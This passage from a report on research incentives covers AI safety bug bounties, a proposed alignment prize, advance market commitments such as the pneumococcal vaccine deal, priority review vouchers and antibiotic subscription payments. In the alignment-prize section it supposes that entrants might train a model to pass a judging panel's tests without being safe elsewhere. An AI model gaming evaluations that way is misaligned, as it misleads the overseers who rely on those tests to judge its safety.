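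Finding a flaw is less useful in AI than in ordinary software, because a programmer can often repair a bug within days, while a fault in a model may have no reliable fix. A bounty can also reduce public knowledge if the company demands secrecy, since people who would have posted an alarming example online send it to the company for money instead. OpenAI had not released its contest entries when Rethink Priorities wrote its report. Companies could largely solve this problem by publishing every entry that is safe to publish.

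The danger grows as models improve. Professional testers can confine a model to an isolated computer while checking whether it can run a phishing campaign, but a careless bounty hunter might let it email real people. Rethink Priorities therefore recommends trials and a yearly safety review rather than a permanent programme. A large reward for demonstrating a dangerous ability is hard to justify unless the organiser controls where people test the model.

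### A billion-dollar prize for alignment

Several people have proposed a prize of around $1 billion for solving the alignment problem. Delaney mentions a prize of perhaps billions of dollars but prefers rewards for smaller advances. Rethink Priorities examined the idea in a 16-hour study whose author had no previous experience with prizes and warned readers to expect mistakes.

The study estimated how much research such a prize might attract by comparing it with the Millennium Prizes, which since 2000 have offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous mathematical problems. Its guesses were that mathematicians had spent 7 million hours on those problems and that a reasonably successful alignment prize would attract one-fortieth as much work, or 175,000 hours. If somebody won the $1 billion, the sponsor would have paid about $5,700 for each hour. At the $150 an hour that Chen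 and colleagues paid experienced researchers, $1 billion would buy 38 times as many hours, if there were enough qualified people.

The comparison is a little unfair to the prize, because the sponsor pays only if somebody solves the problem, and a solution may be well worth $5,700 an hour. According to the study's forecast, a $100 million prize would attract nearly as many entries, which would cut the cost per hour to roughly a tenth. That is a strong argument against offering the full billion, even for someone who favors a prize.

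It is harder to settle who would decide that alignment had been solved. Delaney imagines a diverse panel of safety researchers, all of whom would have to be highly confident. But safety researchers disagree about what the problem is, so a good solution might never satisfy the whole panel. Suppose a team thinks it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving alignment within ten years, and a 50 percent chance of convincing the panel if it does. Its expected winnings are $500,000. Discounted at 30 percent a year for ten years, they are worth about $36,000 today, which is less than two months' pay for one of the researchers in the detector project. A very large prize can therefore be a weak incentive, though teams with better odds would value it more.

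A panel that was easier to convince could also be fooled more easily. Entrants could tailor their proposals to what the judges already believed, or train a model to pass every test the panel was likely to use without making it safe in other situations. The judges could test a method only on existing models, and it might fail on more capable ones. Waiting ten years to find out would make the prize worth even less to entrants. Rethink Priorities also worries that outsiders seeking the prize money might accidentally advance dangerous capabilities.

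The prize would give researchers a strong reason to keep secrets. A team with half a solution could lose $1 billion by publishing it and letting a rival find the other half. If the team kept its result secret, others would waste time rediscovering it. Much alignment research builds on published methods, so even a small increase in secrecy could slow the field. Deciding who deserved the money would also be difficult, because a successful method would probably depend on hundreds of earlier papers.

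Smaller awards along the way would reduce the secrecy. Delaney suggests paying for partial results, and even for promising failures, on condition that the team shares them. The Vesuvius Challenge, a contest to read ancient scrolls burned in a volcanic eruption, did this alongside its grand prize. Scroll Prize's *Open Source Prizes Awarded* lists awards of $3,000 for a mapping tool and for scroll data that other teams could use. A commenter on the forum copy of Delaney's essay says that organisers should put more effort into finding entrants and giving them quick feedback, and that a large prize fund matters less than people think.

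Another reader proposes spending the $1 billion on retrospective prizes. For each of ten years, starting in 2027, a jury would give $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well that year. New juries would judge the same year again after two years, three years and so on up to ten, so there would be 100 awards in all. No one would have to define success beforehand, and a contribution that looked brilliant at first but later proved useless would stop winning.

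The delay would still be costly. Someone who expected to win all ten awards for a year's work would expect to receive $100 million eventually, but at a 30 percent discount rate that would be worth only $31 million when the work was done. Investors could pay researchers earlier in exchange for a share of future awards, but they would want a similar return and would have to predict the decisions of ten different juries.

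## Advance market commitments

In an advance market commitment, sponsors promise to subsidise a future product from any qualifying supplier until a fixed fund runs out, and each supplier agrees to keep selling at a low price afterwards. The arrangement is meant to settle who will manufacture the product, in what quantity and at what price, which a one-time prize for an invention leaves open. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed the idea in 2004 for vaccines against diseases such as malaria, which mainly affect poor countries.

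### Why a company may not build the factory

Suppose a company develops a vaccine for poor countries and builds a factory to make it. Aid agencies are almost its only customers. Once the factory is built, the company cannot get its money back by refusing to sell, so it will accept any price that covers the cost of making another dose. The agencies know this, and campaigners also press for a low price. A company that foresees this doesn't invest, even though the agencies would have been willing to pay more than the production cost. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A patent keeps out imitators, but it does not stop a dominant buyer from driving down the price.

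Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) model the problem in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*. Let c be the cost of making a dose, k the cost of factory capacity per dose, and b the company's share of the gains from trade when it bargains with donors. If the donors owned the factory, they would expand it until the last dose was worth c + k to them. An independent company stops sooner, when the last dose is worth c + k/b to the donors.

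Suppose the first dose is worth $10 to the donors and each additional million doses a year lowers that value by 5 cents. Each dose costs $1 to produce, plus $2 for the factory. Donors who owned the factory would build it to make 140 million doses a year, because the last dose would then be worth $3, the same as its total cost. A company that gets only a quarter of the gains would build for 20 million doses, because the last of those is worth $9, and a quarter of the $8 left after production just covers the $2 for the factory.

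Kremer and colleagues prove that adding a few dollars to the price of each dose until a fund is empty does not increase a single supplier's capacity. The company can still collect the whole fund with a small factory. This takes longer, but interest on the fund makes up for the wait. Tying each supplier's share of the fund to its promised output works better, because a company that promises half the target can never collect more than half the money. The table applies the formulas from Kremer and colleagues to the example.

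| Contract | Capacity, doses a year |
|---|---|
| No commitment | 20 million |
| Fixed fund, paid out per dose | 20 million |
| Share of the fund tied to promised output | 112 million |
| Payment only for meeting the full target | 140 million |

The last contract does best in theory, but donors need to know a lot about the company's costs to set the right target. The third contract became the model for the first real advance market commitment.

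### The pneumococcal contract

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 the World Health Organization estimated that it killed more than 700,000 children under five a year in developing countries. That year five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards vaccines against it. Gavi, an alliance that supports vaccination in poorer countries, launched the scheme in 2009.

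Under Gavi's *Deed of Amendment and Restatement* (2011), the World Bank made a binding offer to pay out up to $1.5 billion of the donors' money. An independent committee approved the WHO's specification and then decided whether each vaccine met it. The committee could loosen the specification if no manufacturer could meet it in time, but could never tighten it. The ban on tightening kept donors from demanding a better vaccine after a supplier had paid for its factory.

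Companies whose vaccines qualified could sign contracts with UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, to offer a fixed number of doses a year for ten years. They had up to five years to build capacity first. The starting price was $7 a dose. The fund paid $3.50 of this, while Gavi and the receiving country paid the other $3.50. Once a supplier had used up its share of the fund, it had to keep selling at no more than $3.50, apart from limited adjustments for inflation and new regulatory costs. The donors were aiming for 200 million doses a year, so a supplier's share was

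$1.5 billion × doses promised per year ÷ 200 million

A supplier that promised 30 million doses a year earned 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. This provided a subsidy of $3.50 a dose on the first 64 million of the 300 million doses it would offer over ten years. If UNICEF bought all 300 million, the supplier would receive $1.275 billion, an average of $4.25 a dose.

However, UNICEF guaranteed to buy only 20 percent of a year's promised supply in the first year, 15 percent in the second and 10 percent in the third, a total of 13.5 million doses worth $94.5 million at the starting price. The company bore the risk that countries would not want the rest. This risk raised the price Pfizer charged, which it cut in 2013 after Gavi guaranteed payment for 80 percent of the doses due over the next few years.

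Gavi's *1st supply agreements* confirms that GSK and Pfizer each signed for 30 million doses in March 2010 and received an allocation of $225 million. UNICEF kept the other 70 percent of the fund for later rounds, partly to attract new manufacturers. The table totals the contracts signed by June 2020.

| Supplier | Doses promised per year | Share of the fund | Lowest price after the subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
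| GSK | 72 million | $540 million | $3.05 |
| Pfizer | 93 million | $697.5 million | $2.90 |
| Serum Institute of India | 10 million | $75 million | $2.00 |

### Children reached and deaths averted

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccines and received more than 160 million doses a year, enough for over 50 million children. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The paper doesn't show how it estimated the lives saved, but the figure is consistent with an earlier evaluation by the Boston Consulting Group. According to Gavi's summary, that evaluation counted 49 million fully vaccinated children by the end of 2014 and estimated that 230,000 to 290,000 deaths were prevented through 2015. Both sets of figures imply roughly five deaths prevented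 for every 1,000 children.

A more recent model is less favourable. Medical Xpress' *Expanding use of pneumococcal conjugate vaccines could save 700,000 children* (2024) reports an estimate of almost 700,000 lives saved between the vaccines' introduction and 2030. That is the same total, but over at least ten more years and across 112 countries instead of Gavi's 73. If the model is right, the vaccines had saved well under 700,000 lives by 2020.

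The two estimates also differ on cost. Kremer and colleagues cite $83 for each disability-adjusted life year (DALY) that the vaccines prevent. A DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. In the newer vaccine study, Chen (2024) estimates 851 international dollars per DALY, a unit that adjusts for local prices. The difference in units probably explains only part of the tenfold gap.

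All of these figures concern the vaccines. Some of the children would have been vaccinated without the commitment, so it saved fewer lives than the vaccines did.

### What the commitment added

To estimate the commitment's effect, Kremer and colleagues compared pneumococcal vaccine with rotavirus vaccine, which protects infants against severe diarrhoea. Gavi paid for both over a similar period, but rotavirus vaccine had no advance market commitment. For each year after a vaccine's introduction, the researchers divided its coverage in Gavi countries by its coverage worldwide. On this measure, Gavi countries caught up with worldwide coverage almost five years faster for pneumococcal vaccine. Shortages of rotavirus vaccine were also worse, which suggests that its makers were slower to add capacity.

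They then calculated that if pneumococcal vaccine had followed the slower path, about 67 million fewer infants would have received it. Each child needs three doses, and each dose prevents about 0.063 DALYs, so over 12 million DALYs would have been lost. If the commitment caused the whole difference, its $1.5 billion prevented DALYs for roughly $120 each, not counting the ordinary cost of the additional doses.

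That condition is far from certain to hold, because the comparison involves only two vaccines, and they differed in more than their funding. Kremer and colleagues considered five other vaccines but found them all unsuitable, three of them because the programmes used older vaccines. Their measure also depends on how quickly other countries adopt a vaccine. If richer countries are slow to adopt it, Gavi countries appear to catch up faster even if they vaccinate no more children. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews of the paper, calls for further checks on the estimates.

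A second independent evaluation, summarised by Gavi, concludes that the commitment sped up adoption and probably raised coverage, but that demand might have been high anyway because the disease killed so many children. Kremer and colleagues say they cannot reliably establish what would have happened without the commitment. They argue that it was still a good bet because the vaccine is so cost-effective that even a small chance of faster adoption would justify the money. That argument is much weaker if preventing a DALY costs ten times what they assumed.

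The commitment did little to encourage invention. One pneumococcal vaccine was already on sale in rich countries, and vaccines covering the strains common in poor countries were in late-stage trials. The MSF Access Campaign (2020), run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, objects that Pfizer and GSK took most of the subsidy for vaccines that were about to reach the market. The Boston Consulting Group likewise found very little effect on research or licensing. The forum post *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* says the scheme sped up both development and distribution by around five years, but the rotavirus comparison measures only coverage, not the speed of development.

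Supporters can reply that by 2007 the main shortage was of factories. This is a good defence of paying for capacity, but not of every claim made for the scheme. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2016) lists faster development among the official aims, so Gavi (2020) went too far in announcing that the scheme had "achieved everything it set out to do".

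### Whether the price was too high

The MSF Access Campaign (2020) argues that a price ceiling below $3.50 might still have attracted the manufacturers if they had disclosed more about their costs. It also warns that countries may be unable to afford the vaccine when they lose Gavi's support. The later price matters more than the subsidy, because GSK and Pfizer contracted to offer 1.65 billion doses, and cutting the price by one dollar a dose would save more than the $1.5 billion fund.

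Kremer and colleagues reply that paying too little can be a worse mistake than paying too much, because too high a price wastes some of the donors' money, while too low a price may keep companies away and leave children without the vaccine. They calculate how high the risk of companies refusing could be before offering $2 instead of $3.50 was no longer worth trying. The limit was 1.5 percent if the donors' next-best health programme prevented a DALY for $1,638, and about 25 percent if it did so for $150. The case for the higher price is therefore very strong for a donor with no cheap alternatives, but only moderate for one that has them.

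The three economists had helped to design the scheme, so they are not neutral judges. Still, they concede that at least one of the two companies would probably have taken part for less, since both kept selling at $2.90 and their costs probably differed substantially. The Serum Institute's price of $2 is weaker evidence because it came ten years later, for a vaccine that was somewhat cheaper to make and had received large grants.

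Some overpayment is hard to avoid when only the companies know their costs. The scheme's expert advisers interviewed people in the industry and hired consultants but still could not narrow down the likely cost of a dose. An offer high enough to attract a high-cost producer gives a low-cost producer a windfall. Donors could reduce the windfall by ordering fewer doses from high-cost producers, but then they would get less vaccine whenever costs turned out to be high.

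### Near and distant technologies

Kremer and Glennerster's original proposal was for vaccines that nobody had yet invented. It needs different contract terms from a scheme to expand production.

The size of the fund matters more for a distant technology, and the way it pays out matters less, because a company deciding whether to start research compares the whole reward with the whole cost. Suppose research costs $300 million and ordinary sales would bring a profit of $100 million, leaving a gap of $200 million. If bargaining leaves the company with half of each subsidy dollar, and the donors recover the other half through lower prices, the fund has to be $400 million. A simple payment per dose can persuade the company to start research, although it was useless for expanding the factory.

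A distant product is also harder to specify. A company might meet every term in the contract with a vaccine that people refuse to take, or that is no longer needed. For example, a malaria vaccine would be useless if genetic engineering had already wiped out the mosquitoes that carry the disease. Kremer and colleagues point out that donors might still accept a useless product. If the money is locked in a fund that pays out only on a sale, the donors and the company both gain by agreeing to a sale and splitting the money.

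Their answer is to make each receiving country pay a small part of the price. A country that has to spend its own money will not order a useless vaccine, and without an order the fund pays nothing. But the charge can also deter countries from ordering a good vaccine they need. The pneumococcal scheme charged as little as 20 cents a dose, and India, by far the largest eligible country, did not join until 2017. Kremer and colleagues estimate that full Indian participation would have expanded the programme by 53 percent. By their figures, dropping the charge everywhere would have been worthwhile if it had even a 9 percent chance of bringing India in. The charge adds little as a test of quality when trials have already shown that a product works.

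Reserving money for later suppliers also works better for technologies that are close to ready. It helped bring in the Serum Institute, whose lower price put pressure on the other two suppliers. When a product does not exist yet, reserving money for later suppliers reduces the reward for whoever invents it first.

A distant technology may be cheaper to support in one way: before the research starts, neither the company nor the donors know what production will cost, so donors don't have to pay the company for private information. If this saving is larger than the additional research cost, donors get better value from the distant technology. Politics favours near technologies, though, because a company with a nearly finished product has a strong reason to lobby for a commitment, while a politician who backs a distant one may have left office before it produces anything. Kremer and colleagues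 suggest launching several commitments together, some for near technologies and some for distant ones.

### Covid-19 vaccines and early money

In 2020 the American government promised Pfizer about $2 billion for 100 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine if regulators authorised it. This was close to the all-or-nothing contract that does best in the theory, and Pfizer signed while it still had a lot left to spend on development. COVAX, an international scheme, offered manufacturers guaranteed orders for developing countries. The American government combined push and pull funding for Moderna's vaccine by paying for much of its development and ordering doses.

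In a pandemic, companies ideally build factories before they know whether the vaccine works. Suppose a factory costs $300 million and the vaccine has a one in five chance of success. If the government pays only on success (pull funding), it must pay $1.5 billion for the company to break even on average. If it also pays $200 million toward the factory at the start, the company risks only $100 million and needs $500 million on success. The government's expected cost is $300 million either way, but with the early payment it has a four in five chance of losing $200 million on a vaccine that fails.

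If the government helps pay for the factory upfront, a company that could not raise $300 million may be able to build it, though like any grant recipient it has less reason to abandon a failing project. The government also has to reduce the promised payment to match, because if it pays for most of the factory and still promises $1.5 billion, it pays for the factory twice.

Speed justifies a good deal of waste in such a case. The director of the Market Shaping Accelerator, which designs pull funding, writes for the Center for Global Development that the capacity to produce three billion courses of Covid-19 vaccine a year was worth about $5,800 per course to the world. Buyers paid between $6 and $40 a course. At those prices, a company had little reason to spend heavily to be ready a few months sooner, however much everyone else would have benefited.

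Push funding also makes it harder to tell what the purchase promise achieved. The Serum Institute received both kinds of money for its pneumococcal vaccine, so the vaccine's low price can't be attributed entirely to either.

### Frontier and the missing final customer

Frontier is a group of buyers, led by the payments company Stripe, that promises to pay for removing carbon dioxide from the air and storing it permanently. It started in 2022 with $925 million to spend by 2030, and the commitment has since grown to $1.8 billion. According to *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, the world had spent only $30 million on carbon removal before then.

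A vaccine still has customers when its subsidy ends, because parents want it for their children and governments can keep buying it at the capped price. Carbon removal is a public good, so few people will pay for it unless a government makes them or buys it on their behalf. Frontier's purchases are therefore meant to support suppliers until a market exists, and Frontier campaigns for policies that would create one after 2030.

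A vaccine company could estimate its later sales from the number of births and a price in its contract, but a carbon-removal company has to guess what governments will do in the 2030s. If it expects them to do nothing, it has to recover the cost of its plant from Frontier's purchases alone, so Frontier has to pay more or accept less carbon removal. Commitments to buy AI safety tools could face the same problem. Frontier also cannot test whether anyone else wants the product by charging a small amount, as Gavi could, so it relies on its own experts to judge what it is buying.

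The Center for Global Development article treats Frontier as evidence that the model works beyond health. Frontier's growth shows that companies will promise large sums for a product with no ordinary customers, but not that the promises have made carbon removal cheap enough for governments to take over the buying.

Few advance market commitments have followed the pneumococcal one in 17 years. The article attributes this to their high cost, the time needed to design them and the shortage of institutions that can run them. It proposes a permanent "AMC bank" to hold donors' money, write standard contracts and arrange independent checks on products. The author's group, the Market Shaping Accelerator, has $10 billion to $12 billion of pull funding schemes that need sponsors, ranging from $12 million for sensors that test drinking water to several billion dollars for a Covid-19 vaccine that would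 work against every variant.

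## Patents, vouchers, subscriptions and user fees in drug research

Most of the money for drug research comes from sales of drugs that competitors may not yet copy, and very little has come from advance market commitments. Governments have added other methods where those sales give companies too little reason to invest.

| Method | Who hands over the money | What triggers payment |
|---|---|---|
| Patent or exclusivity | Patients and insurers, through higher prices | Each sale while rivals cannot copy the drug |
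| Prize fund (proposed) | Insurers or taxpayers | An approved drug that improves health |
| Priority review voucher | Another drug company | Approval of a drug for an eligible disease, then sale of the voucher |
| Antibiotic subscription | A national health service | Each year the drug stays available |
| Regulator user fee | Drug companies | An application, and each year a product stays on the market |

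### Patents and exclusivity

A patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling an invention, normally for 20 years after the application. Regulators grant a separate protection, called exclusivity, by refusing to approve competing copies for a set period. In the United States, exclusivity lasts seven years for an orphan drug, which treats a disease affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans, and 12 years for a biologic, a complex medicine made from living cells.

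Most pills are cheap to copy, but finding out whether they work is expensive. Fewer than 9 percent of the drugs that enter human trials reach the market, according to *Pharmaceutical Regulation and Incentives for Innovation in an International Perspective* (Dubois, 2025). Including the failures, developing a new drug costs over $2 billion on average, which a company could never recover by selling the drug at manufacturing cost.

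Patients and insurers pay that bill, and some patients go without. *Using Value-Agnostic Incentives to Promote Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Madl, 2019) gives the example of Sovaldi, a hepatitis C drug that cures over 95 percent of patients when combined with other medicines. Its list price was $84,000, and about 3.2 million Americans had the disease, so treating them all at that price would have cost $269 billion. Many state Medicaid programmes, which insure people on low incomes, paid only for the sickest. The patients who missed out would have gained far more from the pills than the pills cost to make, and economists call this lost benefit a deadweight loss.

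Higher revenue leads to more new drugs, but the size of the effect is disputed. An early study of the American market found that 10 percent more expected revenue led to about 10 percent more new drugs. Dubois and co-authors later found an increase of only 2.3 percent across 14 large markets, and a more recent estimate is 3 percent. At the lower rate, bringing one more drug to market takes about $2.5 billion in additional revenue. If the later estimates are right, a price cut that reduced revenue by a tenth would reduce the number of new drugs by about 2 to 3 percent.

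Patents work worst when the people who need a drug can't pay for it. Dubois cites research that found a link between new drugs and the burden of disease in rich countries but not in poor ones. Patents also reward some work that does little for health. A company can patent a new formulation of an old drug and delay cheap copies without making patients better off.

Governments sometimes pay for specific research by granting exclusivity, which can be absurdly expensive. An American company that tests a drug in children at the regulator's request gets six more months without competition, whatever the trial finds. Love (2026), in *Proposals for Reforms*, a briefing for the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, says that a trial costing less than $10 million can earn an extension worth billions. For the blood thinner Plavix, the six months preserved over $2 billion in revenue. Love proposes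 that the government commission the trial itself whenever that would be much cheaper. This seems clearly right, but somebody has to vote for a trial's budget, while the cost of an extension is spread across insurance premiums and doesn't appear in any budget.

### Replacing patents with prizes

Love's larger proposal is to stop paying for research through drug prices, an idea known as delinkage. Public and private health insurers would pay into a fund fixed at 0.6 percent of American GDP, which he estimates at $208 billion a year. Any manufacturer could copy a new drug as soon as regulators approved it. The developer would receive a share of the fund, based partly on how much the drug improved health. A developer whose drug earned 5 percent of a year's rewards would receive about $10 billion.

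Between 2 and 5 percent of the rewards would go to people who had openly shared knowledge or materials that helped. To avoid a sudden change, Congress would first cap every drug's exclusivity at 14 years, then shorten it each year while the fund grew.

The fund would be large enough if Congress actually financed it. American regulators approved 55 new drugs in 2023. At that rate, $208 billion a year comes to about $3.8 billion per drug, well above the average cost of developing one. Patients would get new medicines at close to manufacturing cost, and a company would earn little from a drug barely better than an existing one.

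The main opponents are not neutral either. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours strong patents, published *Delinkage Debunked*. Meulenbelt, Brant and Mahlstein wrote *Public R&D and Innovation Prizes* for the European drug industry's trade association.

ITIF doubts that governments would keep paying. It cites research projects that members of the World Health Organization agreed to support. The projects needed $85 million between 2014 and 2017, but countries had committed only $11 million by the end of 2016. Developers would also face the same hold-up problem as vaccine makers, since a government could cut the fund once they had done the research. Fixing the fund by law as a share of GDP would help, but Congress could change the law. Patents have a similar problem, since a government can impose price controls after a company has developed a drug.

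ITIF also argues that a prize fund could not work in one country alone, because companies would ignore any prize smaller than their worldwide revenue from a patented drug. That is true only if the winner must give up its patents everywhere. An American prize that replaced only American exclusivity would have to match only American revenue, a little over 40 percent of the world total.

A harder problem is deciding what each drug is worth. Officials would have to compare a few more months of life for cancer patients with relief from migraine for millions of people, and billions of dollars would depend on the answer. Madl thinks American politicians avoid such choices because voters punish them for appearing to ration care. Patents leave the choice to companies and whoever pays for the drugs, which is easier for politicians to accept but doesn't ensure good priorities.

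Meulenbelt and colleagues say that no medicine has ever reached the market in response to a prize. This is weaker evidence against prizes than it sounds, because the largest prize known, by their account, is the $10 million Ansari X Prize, which is too small to justify spending $2 billion on developing a drug. Prizes are untested at the necessary scale, which is a good reason to try them on one group of drugs before replacing the whole system. Love reports fairly broad support, including from industry, for starting with antibiotics.

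Under a less drastic proposal from Madl, companies that develop drugs with certain federal subsidies would have to auction the patents before selling them or licensing them exclusively. The government could then buy at the second-highest bid. If the two highest bids were $900 million and $700 million, it could pay $700 million and let anyone make the drug. Officials would not have to estimate the drug's value themselves. But bidders who expected the government to buy the patent would have less reason to study the drug carefully, so their bids would become a worse guide to its value.

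David Ridley, an economist at Duke University, and his colleagues have proposed that a funder refund part of the cost of a clinical trial only if the drug fails, which is almost the opposite of a prize. Dubois explains that this suits drugs with moderate expected revenue and fairly cheap trials. The company still wants the drug to succeed because it would earn more from success than from the refund. If it expected no revenue, it would have little reason to try. No government has adopted the scheme.

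### Priority review vouchers

In 2006 Ridley and two co-authors proposed a reward that would require no prize money. A company that wins approval for a drug against a neglected disease receives a voucher for a faster review of a different drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to complete that review in six months instead of ten. The company can use the voucher or sell it. For a drug that earns $600 million a year in profit, reaching the market four months sooner is worth about $200 million.

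Congress created vouchers for tropical diseases in 2007 and for rare childhood diseases in 2012. It later added a third programme for medical countermeasures, such as treatments for use after a biological or chemical attack.

FDA Law Blog's *Can the Tropical PRV Have Its Moment (Again?)* (2025) lists the known prices of tropical disease vouchers. The later prices in the table come from trade reports, including BioSpace's *Jazz Sells Priority Review Voucher for $200M as Program’s Renewal Languishes* (2026), Pharmaceutical Business Review's *Rocket to sell PRV for $180m to advance gene therapy pipeline* and BioSpace's *Denali sells FDA voucher for $195M to support neurodegenerative pipeline* (2026).

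| Date of sale | What earned the voucher | Price |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Leishmaniasis drug | $125m |
| June 2016 | Cholera vaccine for travellers | $290m |
| November 2020 | Chagas disease drug | $98m |
| February 2024 | Chikungunya vaccine | $103m |
| 2025 | Drug for a rare brain tumour | $200m |
| Spring 2026 | Gene therapy for a rare immune disorder | $180m |
| June 2026 | Hunter syndrome drug | $195m |

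A childhood-disease voucher sold for $350 million in 2015, the highest price on record. In October 2026 Ultragenyx agreed to sell one for $210 million (Ultragenyx, 2026), and a week later it agreed to sell another for $203 million.

Vouchers lose value as they multiply because few companies have a drug for which a review four months faster is worth so much. If the four keenest buyers would pay $350 million, $250 million, $150 million and $100 million, a company with the only voucher for sale can get at least $250 million. If four vouchers are for sale, each from a different company, the price falls to about $100 million. Vouchers for childhood diseases came to make up 70 percent of the total awarded, by FDA Law Blog's count. Congress had therefore reduced the reward for tropical medicine by creating the childhood disease programme, even though it left the rules of the tropical disease programme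 unchanged.

The childhood programme lapsed in December 2024, and the blog predicted that scarcity would push voucher prices up again. Prices did rise, but they stayed near $200 million after Congress revived the programme in February 2026, which scarcity alone does not easily explain.

#### Whether vouchers led to new drugs

A useful test comes from RTI International's *Costs and Benefits of Selected Policy Tools to Promote Drug Development* (2017), a study for the US health department. An incentive should lead to drugs that are worth having and that nobody would otherwise develop, and vouchers do badly on the second criterion.

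*Priority without progress*, a study of all 14 tropical disease vouchers awarded between 2007 and 2024, found that the FDA approved the products a median of 8.7 years after another regulator had approved them or patients in an affected country had begun using them. It concluded that the programme mainly rewarded companies for registering established treatments in the United States. One voucher went to the maker of benznidazole, which doctors had used against Chagas disease since the 1970s. American approval may still help some patients, but it is not what Congress meant to reward. The voucher also doesn't require a company to sell the drug cheaply, or at all, in the countries that need it, and the study proposes adding such conditions.

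Kerr, Henry and Miller (2018), in *Is the priority review voucher program stimulating new drug development*, found that more drugs for tropical diseases had entered development. But most of the growth was in malaria and tuberculosis, which attract far more charitable and public money than the other diseases eligible for vouchers. If vouchers had caused the increase, the diseases with less outside funding should have benefited too.

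The evidence on vouchers for childhood diseases is no stronger. *Drug Development* (2020), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found few studies of any of the voucher programmes, and those studies found little or no effect. All seven drug developers that the auditors interviewed said vouchers had influenced their decisions, but companies that can earn $100 million from a voucher have a financial reason to say so. By early 2026 the FDA had awarded 63 vouchers for treatments of 47 rare childhood diseases, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA’s rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill* (2026), but some of those vouchers went to drugs that companies would have developed anyway.

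Vouchers may do more good as a source of cash than as an incentive. Ultragenyx says an earlier voucher sale helped pay for both drugs that earned its 2026 vouchers. Without that money, a small company with few other ways to raise funds might well have dropped one of them. But the cash comes with no conditions, so a company can spend it on something else. Rocket, which sold the $180 million voucher in the table, expects to use the proceeds for heart disease.

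#### Who bears the cost, and the law in 2026

The buyer of a voucher recovers its price from the patients and insurers who pay for the buyer's drug four months earlier. Those patients may benefit from getting the drug sooner. The FDA has to rush a review it would not have chosen to rush, which leaves its staff less time for other applications. The buyer pays the FDA an additional fee for this. According to FDA Law Blog's *The Value of Priority Review Vouchers*, the fees came to almost $44 million for the first 16 vouchers used, or about $2.75 million each. The agency can hire reviewers with that money, but not within the few months that a priority review allows.

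The FDA used to oppose the vouchers for rare childhood diseases. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, reported that officials had seen no evidence the programme worked and wanted it to end in 2016. In its budget request for 2027, the agency now asks Congress to make the programme permanent, according to *Enough Will They-Won't They! FDA Pushes for Permanent Rare Pediatric Disease PRVs* (Snow and Valentine, 2026). Snow and Valentine, who are lawyers for drug developers, welcome the idea. Their best argument is that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, so a reward that Congress renews for a few years at a time cannot do much to start new research. They add that some companies rushed their applications to beat the previous deadline.

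The FDA can currently award vouchers for rare childhood diseases until 30 September 2029, according to its *Rare Pediatric Disease Designation and Priority Review Voucher Programs*. Akin Gump's *Congress Rallies to Extend Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program* (2026) reports that the law that revived the programme also requires new reports on it. The tropical disease programme has no end date, and the countermeasures programme lapsed in October 2023. Companies can sell vouchers from these three programmes but not the newer Commissioner's national priority vouchers, as JD Supra's *Will Congress ‘Give Kids A Chance’ by Resurrecting FDA’s Rare Pediatric PRV* explains.

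### Antibiotics and fixed yearly payments

Bacteria evolve resistance to drugs they are often exposed to, so doctors keep the newest antibiotics for infections that nothing else can cure. Patients take them for days or weeks rather than years, so even a good new antibiotic should have low sales. Most of its value comes from being available if needed, and a company that earns money only from sales gets almost nothing for that.

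Achaogen, a Californian company, won American approval for the antibiotic plazomicin in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. Government grants and contracts had helped pay for the drug's development and got it through its trials, but Achaogen still had to manufacture and distribute it and carry out further studies, and sales fell far short of those costs. Melinta, which had several approved antibiotics, filed for bankruptcy in December 2019.

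Longer exclusivity does little to encourage antibiotic development, because five more years of very low sales are not worth much. The United States tried it in the GAIN Act of 2012. Research that Dubois cites found that the law increased investment and made trials more likely to succeed, but only for drugs based on known technologies. The law produced few truly new antibiotics.

In 2022 the National Health Service (NHS) in England signed contracts to pay Pfizer and Shionogi an annual fee of up to £10 million each for one antibiotic, for up to ten years. The fee doesn't depend on how much of the drug doctors use, so the company has no reason to promote heavy use, and the NHS has no financial reason to choose an older drug for a patient who needs the new one. In 2024 the NHS opened a permanent version of the scheme covering the whole United Kingdom, which pays £5 million to £20 million a year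 for a drug, depending on how it scores against set criteria.

The first two antibiotics were already on the market, so the contracts have shown that a health service can run such a scheme, but not that the scheme leads to new drugs. Even the full £100 million over ten years is small next to an average development cost of over $2 billion, and Britain's payments can change a company's plans only if larger countries make similar payments. A health service can also overpay, since it has to price a drug that it hopes hardly anyone will need.

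The United States could provide a large enough market by itself. Under the PASTEUR bill, the federal government would sign a contract worth $750 million to $3 billion for each important new antibiotic. The 2023 version set aside $6 billion, enough for eight contracts at the lowest price or two at the highest. Versions introduced in 2020, 2021 and 2023 expired without becoming law.

The European Union has been considering a way to reward companies that develop new antibiotics without spending money directly. Each would receive a transferable exclusivity voucher, which would keep cheap copies of some other drug off the market for longer. The company could sell the voucher to the maker of a bestselling drug, so patients with high cholesterol, for example, might end up paying for antibiotics. Dubois argues that this can still cost society less than a cash prize. The government would not have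 to raise taxes, and because makers of generic drugs often charge more than their costs, part of the bestseller's extra profit would come from them rather than from patients. His argument depends on weak competition among generics, since patients and insurers lose more from the delay where competition is strong.

### The fees that fund the regulator

Drug companies also pay for much of the FDA's review of their products. Congress allowed the agency to charge them in 1992, after years of complaints about slow reviews. In the 2025 financial year, the fee for a new drug application with clinical data was about $4.3 million, and companies also paid about $400,000 a year for each product already on the market. Small companies can get the fee waived on their first application, and orphan drugs are generally exempt.

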